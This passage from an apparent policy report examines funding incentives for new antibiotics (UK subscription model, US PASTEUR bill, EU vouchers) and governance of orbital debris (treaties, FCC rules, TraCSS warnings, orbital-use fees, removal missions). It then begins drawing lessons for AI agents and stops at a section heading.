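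The AMR Action Fund invests in companies with drugs in the middle or final stages of testing in patients. More than 20 large drug companies launched it in 2020 with about $1 billion, aiming to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. To qualify for investment, according to the newsletter AMR.Solutions (2026), a drug must attack a microbe that health authorities consider a priority, reduce deaths, and either work in a new way or offer patients a clear advantage over existing treatments.

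Smaller sources fill some of the gaps between these three. INCATE, a European incubator, gives new companies up to €250,000 to gather evidence and build a team. HERA Invest, a €100 million EU programme for several kinds of health threat, lends up to half the cost of a project. A company could in principle move from one funder to the next until its antibiotic was ready for approval.

It would then reach the point where Achaogen failed. These funders help pay for development, but none pays a company year after year to keep an approved antibiotic available. The AMR Action Fund recognises the problem and expects the drugs it backs to be strong candidates for delinked payments like those Britain has tested and the United States has debated. The fund is therefore choosing drugs partly for rewards that don't yet exist in most countries. The fund's Henry Skinner told CIDRAP in early 2026 that, without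 reform, more companies were likely to fail that year even if their science was sound.

Push funding is still worth having because it supports research that would otherwise be too risky, and a funder can direct it at a chosen microbe. But the funder pays whether or not the drug works. A pull incentive shifts the risk of failure to the company and its investors, who will accept it only if they believe the reward will still be there ten years later.

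### Britain's subscription

England's NHS was the first health service in the world to test a delinked payment for antibiotics. The government announced the idea in 2019. The pilot paid for two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* puts the fixed fee at £10 million a year. NHS England (2020) had told companies beforehand that the payment would stay the same whether doctors hardly used a drug or used more of it than expected.

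The pilot showed that a health service could value an antibiotic, write such a contract and run it. It couldn't test whether the payments lead companies to develop new drugs, because both antibiotics in the pilot were already on the market.

A wider scheme opened in August 2024 and covers all four UK nations. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out how a company gets a contract.

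The drug must first qualify by working against a microbe on a WHO priority list. The 2024 round was limited to the most dangerous group on that list. The company must guarantee supply and show that its factories meet standards meant to keep antibiotics out of the environment, where they can encourage resistance. It must also stop linking its sales representatives' pay to how much of the drug they sell.

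An expert panel convened by the body that assesses whether medicines are worth their price to the NHS then scores the drug. England pays £20 million a year for a drug that scores at least 80%, and £15 million, £10 million or £5 million for drugs in lower bands. A drug that scores below 50% gets no contract, but the company can still sell it as usual. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own payments.

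Contracts initially last three years. The NHS can extend them until the drug loses its protection from competitors, up to a maximum of 15 years, and can move a drug to a different band if its value changes.

A drug in the top band for all 15 years would earn £300 million from England, a large contribution to a development cost of $600 million. Only £60 million of the income is guaranteed at the start. A company deciding today whether to begin a ten-year project can't be sure of even that, because its drug doesn't exist yet and the criteria may change every year. The shorter commitment protects taxpayers from paying for a drug that bacteria have become resistant to, but it also weakens the incentive to develop one.

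The total budget is also limited. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* puts it at £100 million a year, enough for at most five drugs in the top band.

The scheme has also been slow to start. In 2025 the UK government expected to offer contracts in spring 2026. Its next progress report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026), came out on 4 December 2026. According to *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026), the report gives 2027 as the starting date.

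Even when the payments begin, Britain can't create a market alone. A new antibiotic can help patients in every country, including those whose governments paid nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay. If few countries follow the British model, which the Public Accounts Committee called world-leading, companies will treat the payments as a bonus for drugs they had already decided to develop. Britain's National Audit Office has asked the government to consider how it will track the scheme's results, including any effect on research, but that effect will be hard to detect while only one medium-sized country is paying.

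### The American bill

The United States could make a larger difference because its proposed payments are much bigger. Under the PASTEUR bill, the federal government would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each antibiotic or antifungal drug it selected. Contracts could last ten years, or until a generic version arrived. *The PASTEUR Act* (2026), from Senator Michael Bennet's office, puts the total cost at $6 billion.

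Unlike in Britain, the government would pay only the difference each year between the contract amount and the company's net revenue from the drug. The table shows the payments for a contract worth $100 million a year, counting all sales as net revenue.

| Sales of the drug | Government pays | Company receives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 million | $100 million |
| $25 million | $75 million | $100 million |
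| $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| $120 million | Nothing | $120 million |

The second row shows the drug given to 5,000 patients. Doubling its sales would save the government $25 million and earn the company nothing extra, so the company would have no reason to encourage unnecessary use. The incentive to sell would return only if sales passed $100 million, which is unlikely for a drug that doctors keep in reserve.

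A top contract of $300 million a year for ten years would cost $3 billion, so two could use up the whole budget. At $75 million a year, the budget would cover eight drugs. Subtracting sales revenue would stretch it somewhat further. The cost is spread over many years, whereas treating the most common multidrug-resistant infections caught in health care costs the country more than $4.6 billion every year. The bill would remove only part of that expense, and only if the new drugs worked.

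AMR.Solutions, whose author is also an executive at a company that develops antifungal drugs, cites an estimate that the bill could save 9.9 million lives and return 125 times its cost. Any such estimate depends on how many additional drugs the payments would produce, and no country has yet run a scheme large enough to find out.

Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020. It had never received a floor vote when they reintroduced it in the House in February 2026. A Senate version followed in June. According to Amanda Jezek of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which helped redraft the bill, lawmakers had found the funding mechanism too complicated and doubted that it would produce really good drugs. Some also worried that the health department would have too much freedom to decide who got contracts and how large they were, Jezek told CIDRAP.

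The 2026 version addresses the last concern with a points system much like Britain's. A drug would earn points for helping patients more than existing treatments, for attacking microbes in a new way and for benefiting public health. It would need a minimum score to get any contract, and a higher score would bring a larger contract. The system would limit officials' discretion, but they would still have to decide how many points each feature deserves.

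The Orphan Drug Act faced less resistance over money because its main reward, exclusivity, needed no large appropriation. It also had campaigners like Abbey Meyers, whose son's illness lasted for years. Most people who will need a new antibiotic in 2035 don't know it yet, and a patient with a resistant infection usually recovers or dies within weeks. This leaves most of the lobbying to doctors' societies and the drug companies that would receive the payments.

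### Europe's voucher

The European Union's medicines reform of November 2026 rewards antibiotic development without a large budget. A company that develops a priority antibiotic receives a transferable exclusivity voucher, which it can use to extend the market exclusivity of another of its medicines or sell to a company with a more profitable one.

Suppose European health systems spend €400 million a year on a heart medicine, and competition would halve that bill once the medicine's exclusivity ended. If a voucher delays competition by a year, the health systems pay an extra €200 million. The heart medicine's maker might pay the antibiotic's developer €150 million for the voucher and keep the other €50 million, although it has done nothing about resistance.

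The cost therefore falls on the people who take the heart medicine and on whoever pays for it. They have no special connection to antibiotics, and the cost depends on the heart medicine's sales, not on the antibiotic's value. Paying the developer €150 million directly would have been cheaper. The voucher's advantage is political, because health spending in the EU is mainly a national matter. A direct payment of that size would require many governments to agree on their shares, while the voucher needs no budget.

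A voucher also doesn't solve the problem that ruined Achaogen. The developer can sell the voucher only once and then depends on sales of the antibiotic, which will still be low. The reform therefore adds a voluntary subscription model, under which member states can jointly promise a company revenue or a minimum purchase over several years. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) includes a statement from a German network on resistance that regards the two measures as complementary, with the voucher encouraging development and the subscription keeping the drug on the market.

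The network wants Germany to join and to find long-term funding for it. The weakness is that participation is voluntary, so each country can again leave the cost to others. If most do, companies will have to rely mainly on the voucher. Most of the reform won't apply until December 2028, so neither measure is likely to help a company that is short of money now.

### Paying people to use less

These rewards would do little good if overuse by doctors and farmers made bacteria resistant to new antibiotics as fast as companies could supply them. Delinkage removes the seller's reason to encourage overuse, but doctors still have their own reasons to overprescribe. For example, writing a prescription is often quicker than explaining to a worried parent why a child with a cold doesn't need one.

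Since 2018, Japan's health system has paid clinics a fee when a doctor examines a young child with a cold or an upset stomach, decides against antibiotics and tells the parents why. In *Japan's bold experiment to curb antibiotic misuse has been a huge success*, Lanese (2026) asks whether the United States should copy the idea. Like the orphan drug incentives, the fee sometimes rewards people for what they would have done anyway, in this case doctors who would not have prescribed anything. But each payment is small, and the health system avoids paying for some unnecessary drugs.

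England has reduced antibiotic use mainly through guidance and support for prescribers. Pharmacies dispensed 1.1 million fewer antibiotic prescriptions from general practices in the year to spring 2024 than in the year before, a fall of about 3%. Resistance has still worsened. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) gives the latest count for England, and Euronews' *Antibiotic-resistant infections hit 400 a week in England despite falling drug use* (2026) contrasts the rise in infections with the fall in use. Infections might have risen faster without the cuts, but the cuts were not enough to reverse the trend.

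A statistical model published in October 2026 suggests that 10% lower antibiotic use worldwide would mean about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year. That is roughly 3% of the deaths ReAct attributes to resistance, and only 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. The model combines data on antibiotic use in 114 countries with tests of more than 30 million bacterial samples. The estimate comes from comparing countries and years that may also differ in ways other than antibiotic use, and poorer countries supplied relatively little of the data.

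As a share of bacterial deaths, the gain would be smallest in sub-Saharan Africa, where the risk of dying from a bacterial infection is highest. Many people there still can't get the antibiotics they need, and a general cut in use could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. Limits therefore have to target unnecessary prescriptions, which is harder than reducing the total, and they can't replace vaccines, clean water or new drugs.

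Britain comes closer than any of the international bodies to owning its part of the problem. Its current plan assigns 503 tasks to named departments and agencies. The programme has had substantial funding for years, the NHS can write stewardship rules into its contracts, and the Public Accounts Committee can call officials to explain the results. In 2025 the committee found that the previous plan had made very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people and that the new plan's targets were less ambitious. According to Marshall, the December 2026 progress report says that the new plan is not yet having the expected impact either.

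The British government can address some of the causes the committee identified, such as badly managed wastewater and hospital buildings that are hard to keep clean. It has no authority over others, such as antibiotic use in the countries from which travellers bring home resistant bacteria.

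## Who is responsible for orbital debris?

Nearly all identifiable debris remains under some state's jurisdiction, but no treaty requires that state to remove it. A committee of space agencies leads the technical work but can only give advice. Satellite companies must obey rules set by national licensing bodies, above all the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose main job is to regulate communications. Governments pay for the few attempts to remove old debris and have mostly started with their own objects.

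### How debris makes more debris

Space debris is any artificial object in orbit that no longer works, such as a dead satellite, a discarded rocket stage or a fragment of either. In low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 km above the ground, objects travel at seven or eight kilometres a second. At that speed a piece the size of a marble can disable a satellite.

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), NASA scientists Kessler and Cour-Palais described how collisions between satellites could produce fragments that cause further collisions. Doubling the number of objects in orbit roughly quadruples the collision rate, because 10 objects form 45 pairs that could collide, while 20 form 190. Using their model, they estimated that a debris belt could begin to form before 2000 and become a serious problem in the following century, but that early limits on launches and operations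 could delay it considerably.

Debris stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes. At 400 or 500 km, enough air remains to drag most of it down within years. At 800 or 900 km it can stay up for a century or more, and the two events that added the most fragments to low orbit both happened at about that height, according to Wikipedia's *Space debris*. In January 2007 China tested a missile by destroying one of its own old weather satellites, which left more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251. Orbital Radar's *Kessler Syndrome* says the collision created about 2,000 new fragments.

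On 2 November 2026, the world's tracking networks had about 47,360 objects in their catalogues, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). About 15,800 were working satellites, and about 3,800 were satellites that had stopped working. ESA also estimates that 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm across are in orbit, most of them too small to track. More than 11,000 of the working satellites belong to Starlink, the internet service run by the American company SpaceX, according to a count reported by Unmanned Airspace.

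Explosions still produce more debris than collisions. In its annual report on the space environment, ESA (2026) counts an average of nearly ten accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades. Leftover fuel is one cause, so operators can prevent some explosions by emptying the tanks when a mission ends. But in ESA's simulations, collisions keep adding debris to low orbit even if all launches stop. If present trends continue for 200 years, the risk will be about four times the level ESA treats as a first target for sustainability. ESA is still revising these long-range models, so that estimate may change.

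Low orbits are a common resource. An operator gets all the revenue from its satellite but bears only part of the collision risk that the satellite adds.

### What it means to own a dead satellite

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, even after it stops working. Space law has no equivalent of the maritime rule that lets a crew claim a reward from the owner for rescuing an abandoned ship, so a company that wanted to remove an old Russian rocket stage would need Russia's consent. States have a reason to guard this right, because a spacecraft that can seize a dead satellite could also seize a working one.

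Under a second treaty, the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if no one was careless. This rule has had some effect. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

For damage in orbit, the victim's government has to prove fault, which the Convention doesn't define. The 2009 collision shows how hard that would be. Cosmos 2251 had been dead for years and could not move, but leaving a dead satellite in orbit broke no binding international rule. Iridium could steer its satellite but had no warning of the collision. Russia was also arguably a launching state for both satellites, which further complicated the case. Iridium 33 had gone up on a Russian rocket, and the Convention counts both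 the state that launches an object and the state that orders the launch as launching states. Neither government brought a claim.

In that case, everyone at least knew which two objects had collided. An operator whose satellite suddenly stops transmitting may suspect that a two-centimetre fragment hit it, but has little chance of finding out whose it was. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) point out that liability could make operators take account of the risk they create, but only if victims can trace the damage and governments enforce the Convention. They add that nobody has seriously tested it at scale.

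### From a NASA office to the United Nations

NASA set up a small office for orbital debris in 1979, and for years it was the closest thing to a lead body. NASA held the first conference on the subject in 1982 and began exchanging research with other agencies. In 1993 it founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) with the European, Japanese and Russian space agencies. Nine more agencies have joined since, including those of China and India.

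In guidelines published in 2002, the committee advised operators to release as little debris as possible, prevent explosions, avoid collisions, and clear the busiest regions when a mission ends. It recommended that satellites and rocket stages in low orbit come down within 25 years of the mission's end. The UN's committee on outer space endorsed a simpler set in 2007, without the 25-year figure, and adopted 21 broader guidelines on the long-term use of space in 2019. The UN committee decides by consensus, so one government can block a stricter text.

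All of this is soft law. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test in 2007, its space agency already belonged to the IADC, whose guidelines advised against destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris. Russia, whose agency was a founding member, did the same in 2021. Neither country faced a penalty under the guidelines. Space agencies don't control their countries' armed forces, so an agreement among agencies was unlikely to stop a missile test.

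The guidelines have influenced ordinary operators more, partly because governments and standards bodies have based binding rules on them. How much more depends on which satellites one counts. ESA found that, of the satellites under 1,000 kg that finished their missions in low orbit since 2020, between 86% and 99%, depending on size, were in orbits low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any action by the operator. Only 57% of heavier satellites were set to come down in time.

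Satellites that have to move to meet the limit are a better test of effort. Over the past decade, the share that met it ranged from 5% to 85% a year, with a rising trend. For a stricter five-year limit, the range was 5% to 65%. Rocket stages did better, at 45% to 90% for the longer limit and 30% to 80% for the shorter one. The share of used stages that companies deliberately steered back into the atmosphere also rose, from 10% to over 65% in ten years.

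Large constellations, fleets of satellites that work together, account for some of the improvement. Many of them fly low, where a dead satellite soon falls out of orbit. Their operators may choose low orbits for commercial reasons as much as to comply, since a shorter distance to the ground gives internet users a faster connection. If a future service worked better from 1,000 km, the improvement could reverse.

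Even the usual target of disposing of 90% of retired satellites is too low for a much larger fleet. If companies kept 100,000 satellites in orbits too high for air drag to clear them, and replaced each one after five years, they would retire 20,000 a year. A 90% success rate would leave 2,000 new derelicts every year, more than half as many as have built up since 1957, while a 99% rate would leave 200. ESA says the rate has to approach 100%.

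In 2023 ESA tightened its debris standard, which now requires objects to leave low orbit within five years and to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than a centimetre before they come down. The standard binds only ESA's projects, so ESA also organised the Zero Debris Charter, under which governments and companies commit to stop creating debris by 2030. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory that misses the targets faces no penalty.

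The European Commission proposed a binding law, the EU Space Act, in June 2025. As proposed, it would apply from 2030 to European operators and to foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. This would give the EU some influence over satellites it does not license, similar to the influence the United States already has.

### How a radio regulator came to enforce debris rules

A satellite is useless if its operator can't communicate with it, and private operators in the United States need the FCC's permission to use radio frequencies. The FCC can therefore stop a satellite before launch by refusing a licence. NASA has the expertise but can only give orders to its own missions and contractors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries, but not what a satellite does in between.

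The FCC began requiring debris plans from all applicants in 2004 and updated its rules in *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020). In 2022 it voted 4–0 to replace its 25-year guideline with a five-year limit and gave companies two years to adapt, according to the space news outlet Payload. The rule covers satellites that end their missions in low orbit, or pass through it, and will fall back into the atmosphere without being steered. They must come down as soon as practicable and within five years of ending their missions, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal.

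Foreign companies also need the FCC's approval to serve American customers, and the FCC applies its debris rules to them. This gives them a reason to comply that the UN guidelines never provided. It works somewhat like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, since a company that wants access to the market has to accept the rules.

The FCC issued its first fine for orbital debris in October 2023. Dish, a satellite television company, had promised the FCC that it would retire a satellite called EchoStar-7 to an orbit about 300 km above the ring where television satellites operate. The satellite ran short of fuel, and Dish left it only about 122 km above. Dish admitted liability and paid $150,000. The FCC held Dish to the plan it had submitted to get its licence. The five-year rule did not apply, because EchoStar-7 was far above low orbit.

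The $150,000 fine was tiny for a company with revenue of more than $16 billion a year. A satellite can earn far more than that from a few extra months of television, so the fine alone may not have made it worthwhile for Dish to keep enough fuel in reserve. An operator has more to lose if the FCC refuses its next licence, so the threat of refusal is probably a stronger deterrent.

The FCC has lasting funding and power over licence holders, and it answers to Congress and the courts. Its mandate is weaker, because Congress told it to license radio in the public interest but did not explicitly put it in charge of debris. Before the 2022 vote, leaders of the House science committee from both parties questioned whether the FCC had the authority to act. The FCC also doesn't license the US government's own satellites or set disposal limits for the rocket stages that put satellites in orbit. The FAA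 proposed a 25-year limit that would have covered those stages, but withdrew it in early 2026, according to SpaceNexus' *Space Debris Regulations*.

The FCC also wants more satellites in orbit. On 22 July 2026 it replaced its satellite licensing rules with a framework called Part 100 (DLA Piper, *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process*, 2026). In a statement on the vote, the FCC (2026) compared the new system to an "assembly line" and looked forward to companies operating hundreds of thousands of satellites, data centres and other craft. In October it approved another 15,000 satellites for SpaceX, according to the trade publication SatNews (2026). These will fly very low, where drag clears dead satellites quickly.

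Faster licensing has not removed the debris requirements. A company can now get a conditional licence before its debris plan is final, but it may not launch until the FCC has approved the plan, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). FOD News reports that licence holders must also continuously share precise data on their satellites' positions with an approved tracking service. But these conditions apply to each satellite and do not limit how many satellites share an orbit.

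### Who warns satellites about collisions?

To avoid collisions, someone has to track thousands of objects, predict their paths and warn operators when two will pass too close. For decades the US military did this for everybody, because it already tracked objects in space for its own purposes. As commercial satellites multiplied, the Trump administration decided in 2018 that a civilian agency should take over. It chose the Commerce Department's small Office of Space Commerce, which has since built the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS).

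The second Trump administration has twice tried to stop funding TraCSS. In 2025 it proposed cutting the office's budget to about $10 million, from $65 million in 2024. It argued that private companies could provide the warnings, according to The Space Review. Industry groups replied that hardly any commercial market existed because European and Chinese authorities gave such data to their operators free. Associations representing more than 450 companies lobbied to keep TraCSS, and Senate appropriators called the work "inherently governmental", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA's TraCSS Space Traffic System*. Congress provided $52.5 million for 2026.

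In April 2026 the administration asked for only $11 million for 2027. It planned to archive the test version of TraCSS and design a new way to run and fund the service, possibly with user fees. An executive order in December 2025 had already dropped the requirement to provide basic warnings for free. In May a House committee approved $50 million, according to SpaceNews' *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*.

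TraCSS has kept growing during the dispute. It had 35 organisations as pilot users in April and 94 by December, with 15,635 satellites between them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). That is almost as many satellites as ESA counts as working. Fourteen governments outside the United States also have accounts. Yet the service was still officially a pilot in August. Jewett (2026) attributes this to its unsettled budget in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*. An anonymous industry source quoted in FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* considers it effectively operational.

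Charging for collision warnings could save public money, but it would also discourage some operators from using them. A university with one small satellite might go without, and if its satellite then hit another, the fragments would threaten operators who had paid. Warnings should arguably be free because they protect other operators as well as the ones who receive them.

In January 2026 SpaceX announced its own collision-warning service, Stargaze, which it plans to offer free to operators that share their manoeuvre plans, according to SpaceNews' *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees*. This is what Olson's theory predicts of a member with a very large stake. SpaceX has most of the world's working satellites, so it gains enough from safer orbits to pay for a service that others can use. The service also gives other operators a selective incentive to contribute, since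 they get the warnings only if they share their plans.

But SpaceX could change the terms or stop the service at any time, and its rivals would have to tell it where they planned to move their satellites. In September, SpaceX agreed to exchange Stargaze data for access to a precise US military catalogue, according to a Breaking Defense report cited in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). Companies that sell tracking data worry about competing with a free service that has such access. If they leave the market and Congress stops funding TraCSS, many operators would depend on SpaceX for their warnings.

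The Office of Space Commerce may take on more work even as its budget shrinks. In March 2026 it proposed a single application process for new kinds of missions that no existing licence clearly covers. Its director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee that without a change the United States might not fully meet its treaty duty to supervise private activity in space. He also conceded that the proposed budget would not cover the new role, according to Payload's *TraCSS Looms Large Over Mission Authorization Hearing*. Subcommittee members asked who would pay if a mission the office had certified caused damage.

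### Charging for a place in orbit

Warnings and disposal rules don't change the basic incentive to launch too many satellites. Suppose a satellite would earn its operator $300,000 a year after costs. By crowding the orbit, it would add $100 a year of expected loss to each of 5,000 other satellites, or $500,000 in all. The operator would launch it, even though all operators together would be $200,000 a year worse off.

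A use fee is a charge on each use of a common resource, set to match the cost that the use imposes on others. With a fee of $500,000 a year, launching would lose the operator $200,000, so it would not launch. The fee would not stop every satellite, as two other imaginary cases show.

| Satellite | Operator earns per year | Loss to others, and fee | Operator's result after fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the crowded orbit | $300,000 | $500,000 | Loses $200,000 |
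| The same satellite in a quieter orbit | $280,000 | $200,000 | Gains $80,000 |
| A more valuable satellite in the crowded orbit | $700,000 | $500,000 | Gains $200,000 |

The first operator would choose the crowded orbit, where it earns $20,000 more, but a fee would lead it to move to the quieter one. A regulator would need to know only how much risk each satellite added, not what it earned, because operators would weigh the fee against their own earnings.

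Rao and colleagues estimated what such a fee could achieve. They modeled how satellites and debris accumulate and how often they collide, and fitted this part of the model to ESA's debris data and other satellite records up to 2017. They assumed that companies launch satellites for as long as doing so is profitable, given the risk of losing them. They projected launches to 2040 on this basis, then calculated how many launches would maximize the value of the whole industry and what fee would reduce launches to that number.

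The best fee began at about $14,900 per satellite per year in 2020 and rose by roughly 14% a year, to about $235,000 in 2040. For comparison, an average satellite made about $2.1 million in profit in 2015. The fee raised the industry's long-run value from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. That value is what all its future profits are worth today, after allowing for satellites lost in collisions. When the researchers varied the model's inputs within plausible limits, the fee multiplied the industry's 2040 value by 4.2 to 6.5 in 95% of cases.

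Rao and colleagues describe their figures as correct only to an order of magnitude. Their model left out the possibility of a runaway cascade, so it probably understates the fee's value. It also used no data from large constellations, and annual launches have since risen from 466 satellites in 2017 to more than 4,000 in 2025.

A company with a large constellation bears more of the risk it creates. If the operator in the example owned 3,000 of the 5,000 other satellites, $300,000 of the expected loss would be its own. It would break even on the new satellite, and the fee would need to cover only the $200,000 that fell on others. But Rao and colleagues warn that a large operator might deliberately impose more risk on its competitors.

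They prefer an annual fee to a single charge at launch. A company that has already paid a launch charge saves nothing by removing an old satellite, but an annual fee gives it a reason to do so every year. A disposal rule, like a launch charge, gives the company no reason to remove a satellite that is still working, because the five years begin only when the mission ends.

The main objection is that no institution can charge such a fee worldwide. If the United States charged $235,000 a year per satellite and another country charged nothing, a company with 1,000 satellites could save $235 million a year by getting its licence there. Countries that charged less would attract the industry, while the debris would endanger everyone's satellites.

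Rao and colleagues say countries could charge the fee without a world tax authority. Each would collect it from its own operators and keep the money, as long as all charged the same amount for the same risk. The Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for supervising their companies. A group of Pacific island countries does something similar with tuna, selling fishing days in their own waters at or above an agreed minimum price. But those countries already had a fisheries agreement to build on, and each controls waters where the boats want to fish. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, notes that more than 30 countries own satellites, and all of them would have to agree on the fee.

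The government of a large market could start alone by charging operators a fee for each satellite that serves its customers, wherever the operator got its licence. The FCC already applies its debris rules on this basis. The fee would not cover satellites that serve only other countries, and probably not military ones. In December 2018, 430 of the 1,957 working satellites had acknowledged military users.

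### Who pays to remove old debris?

A fee on working satellites doesn't bring down a rocket stage that has been in orbit since 1985. Removing it would benefit every operator nearby, but none would gain enough to pay for the work alone, so companies that sell debris removal have had to find government customers.

Japan's space agency hired Astroscale, a Tokyo company, to inspect a Japanese rocket stage about 11 metres long that had been in orbit since 2009. In 2024, Astroscale's spacecraft came within about 15 metres of the stage, even though the stage had no working equipment to help another spacecraft find or approach it. The agency then gave Astroscale a second contract to send another spacecraft to catch the stage and bring it down.

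In 2020, ESA signed an €86 million contract with ClearSpace, a Swiss start-up, to remove a roughly 100 kg piece of a European rocket. In 2023, before ClearSpace could launch, trackers noticed new fragments around the target, which suggested that a smaller piece of debris had hit it. ESA later switched the target to one of its own old satellites and brought in the German company OHB to lead the mission.

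Both customers chose to remove objects that belonged to them or their members, which avoided the problem of consent. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it means governments choose targets partly by nationality, not just by danger. Many of the most dangerous objects are large rocket stages that the Soviet Union and Russia left at altitudes of 800 km and above. Western governments would benefit if these stages were removed, but can't lawfully touch them without Russia's consent.

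Orbital Radar cites models in which removing about five large objects a year from the crowded bands would stabilise the orbital environment. At the price of ClearSpace's contract, that would cost €430 million a year. This rough estimate could be too high because first missions cost more than routine ones, or too low because the objects that matter most weigh several tonnes and would be harder to catch. The total is small compared with the value Rao and colleagues assign to the satellite industry, but the operators who would benefit have no fund to contribute to.

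Governments are also starting to pay for the removal of newer satellites. In October 2026, two US defence agencies awarded Firefly, D-Orbit, Katalyst and Starfish Space contracts for vehicles that can take satellites out of orbit, SatNews reported. Regular orders like these could lower prices for everyone, including governments that later want to remove older debris.

Removing debris may achieve little by itself if launching stays free. Suppose companies will accept a 0.1% chance of losing a satellite each year. If a government uses taxpayers' money to remove enough debris to halve the risk, companies can profitably launch more satellites until it is back at 0.1%. Rao and colleagues tested a very generous case, in which somebody removed half of all debris every year at no cost. At best, this recovered 9.5% of the value the industry lost through overcrowding, and at worst the extra launches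 increased the loss by about 3%.

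## What do the three cases teach, and does it carry over to AI?

The three older problems ended up with very different institutions. American patients with rare diseases got a law and an office to run it. Antimicrobial resistance got a global plan that no government has to follow, and satellite companies got their strictest debris rules from a radio regulator. The comparison suggests several lessons for AI agents, but each fits at least one case badly. AI also differs from all three in ways that make some remedies easier and others harder.

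| | Rare diseases (United States) | Antimicrobial resistance | Orbital debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of good | Ordinary product with too few buyers | Overused common resource, plus too few new drugs | Overused common resource |
| Who is harmed | Patients with a known disease | Anyone who later catches a resistant infection | Satellite operators and their customers |
| Can anyone trace the harm? | To a disease, but nobody caused it | Rarely to particular prescriptions | Only if the object was big enough to track |
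| Who pressed for action | Patients and their families | Scientists and doctors | NASA scientists, later satellite companies |
| Lead body | FDA's orphan products office | Quadripartite | Committee of space agencies, with the FCC setting US rules |
| Its powers | Decides which drugs qualify for rewards | Advice only | Advice only for the committee, but the FCC can refuse a licence |
| Source of money | Taxpayers, and buyers who pay higher prices | Donations, charities and national budgets | Government agencies' budgets |
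| Years from recognition to a funded mandate | About 20 (1963 to 1983) | More than 70 (1945 to 2019), and still underfunded | 1 for research (1978 to 1979), 26 for US rules (1978 to 2004), none yet for worldwide removal |
| Result | Many more drugs, but none for most diseases | Resistance still worsening | Better disposal, but debris still growing |

The length of the delay depends on which events mark its start and end. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) describes a fast first response to resistance. Researchers saw penicillin-resistant infections in 1942, and Fleming, who had discovered the drug, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Britain restricted sales two years later, in 1947. By 1953 the FDA had made antibiotics prescription-only, and one of its officials listed resistance among the reasons. The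 70 years in the table are the wait for an international fund, which came long after these national controls.

### Testing five lessons

The rare-disease campaign suggests that governments act sooner when victims organise. An FDA committee gave up on orphan drugs in 1975, but President Reagan signed a law less than three years after Abbey Meyers testified. Patients with resistant infections are rarely ill long enough to organise, and the international response has been slow.

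Space debris fits this lesson worst. NASA opened its debris office when a chain of collisions was still only a forecast. Satellite companies are now organised enough that they helped save TraCSS, the US collision-warning service, but they have less reason to demand launch fees, since they would have to pay them. *Earth's Congested Orbit*, in The Politic, notes that removing debris matters little to most people, so voters are unlikely to demand the fees for them. Organisation seems to help most when the victims want something that others will pay for.

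Another possible lesson is that funding is more dependable when a law commits it. The orphan drug tax credit was available to every company that qualified, whereas the grants that the same Act merely authorised got no budget in the first two years. TraCSS depends on Congress for funding each year and has twice come close to losing it. Antimicrobial resistance fits this lesson less well, because drug companies put about $1 billion into the AMR Action Fund without a law requiring it. But that money supports development, not the continued supply of approved antibiotics, so a law may matter less for raising money than for making it last.

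The debris case also suggests that rules come fastest from a body that already issues licences. The FCC didn't need a treaty, because satellite companies already needed its permission. But a licensing system can approve a harmful use as quickly as it restricts one. Stewart recounts that researchers discovered by accident in 1949 that antibiotics made livestock grow faster, and by 1951 the United States had licensed feed containing them. Britain followed in 1953, although members of Parliament seem to have known the risks. An official report did not recommend a partial ban until 1969.

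The licensing lesson applies even less well to rare diseases. The FDA already had to approve every new drug, but its power to refuse approval was useless when companies weren't applying.

Advice from a coordinating body without a budget or powers is more useful when somebody with power is ready to adopt it. The space agencies' debris committee can't order anyone to do anything, but its guidelines gave governments and standards bodies a basis for binding rules. The Quadripartite's record, by contrast, might suggest that such bodies produce only declarations.

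Companies can game a reward even when its target is exact. The Orphan Drug Act, the main example of gaming, set its target at fewer than 200,000 patients, and companies met it by dividing common diseases into smaller ones. The number was a poor stand-in for what Congress wanted, which was drugs that nobody would otherwise develop. Britain's antibiotic scheme relies on a panel's judgement, which is less exact but may be harder to exploit. Nobody knows yet, because the wider scheme hasn't started paying companies. The debris case has no large reward to game, but its disposal rule has a similar weakness, since the five-year limit starts only when the operator ends the mission.

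### How much can three cases show?

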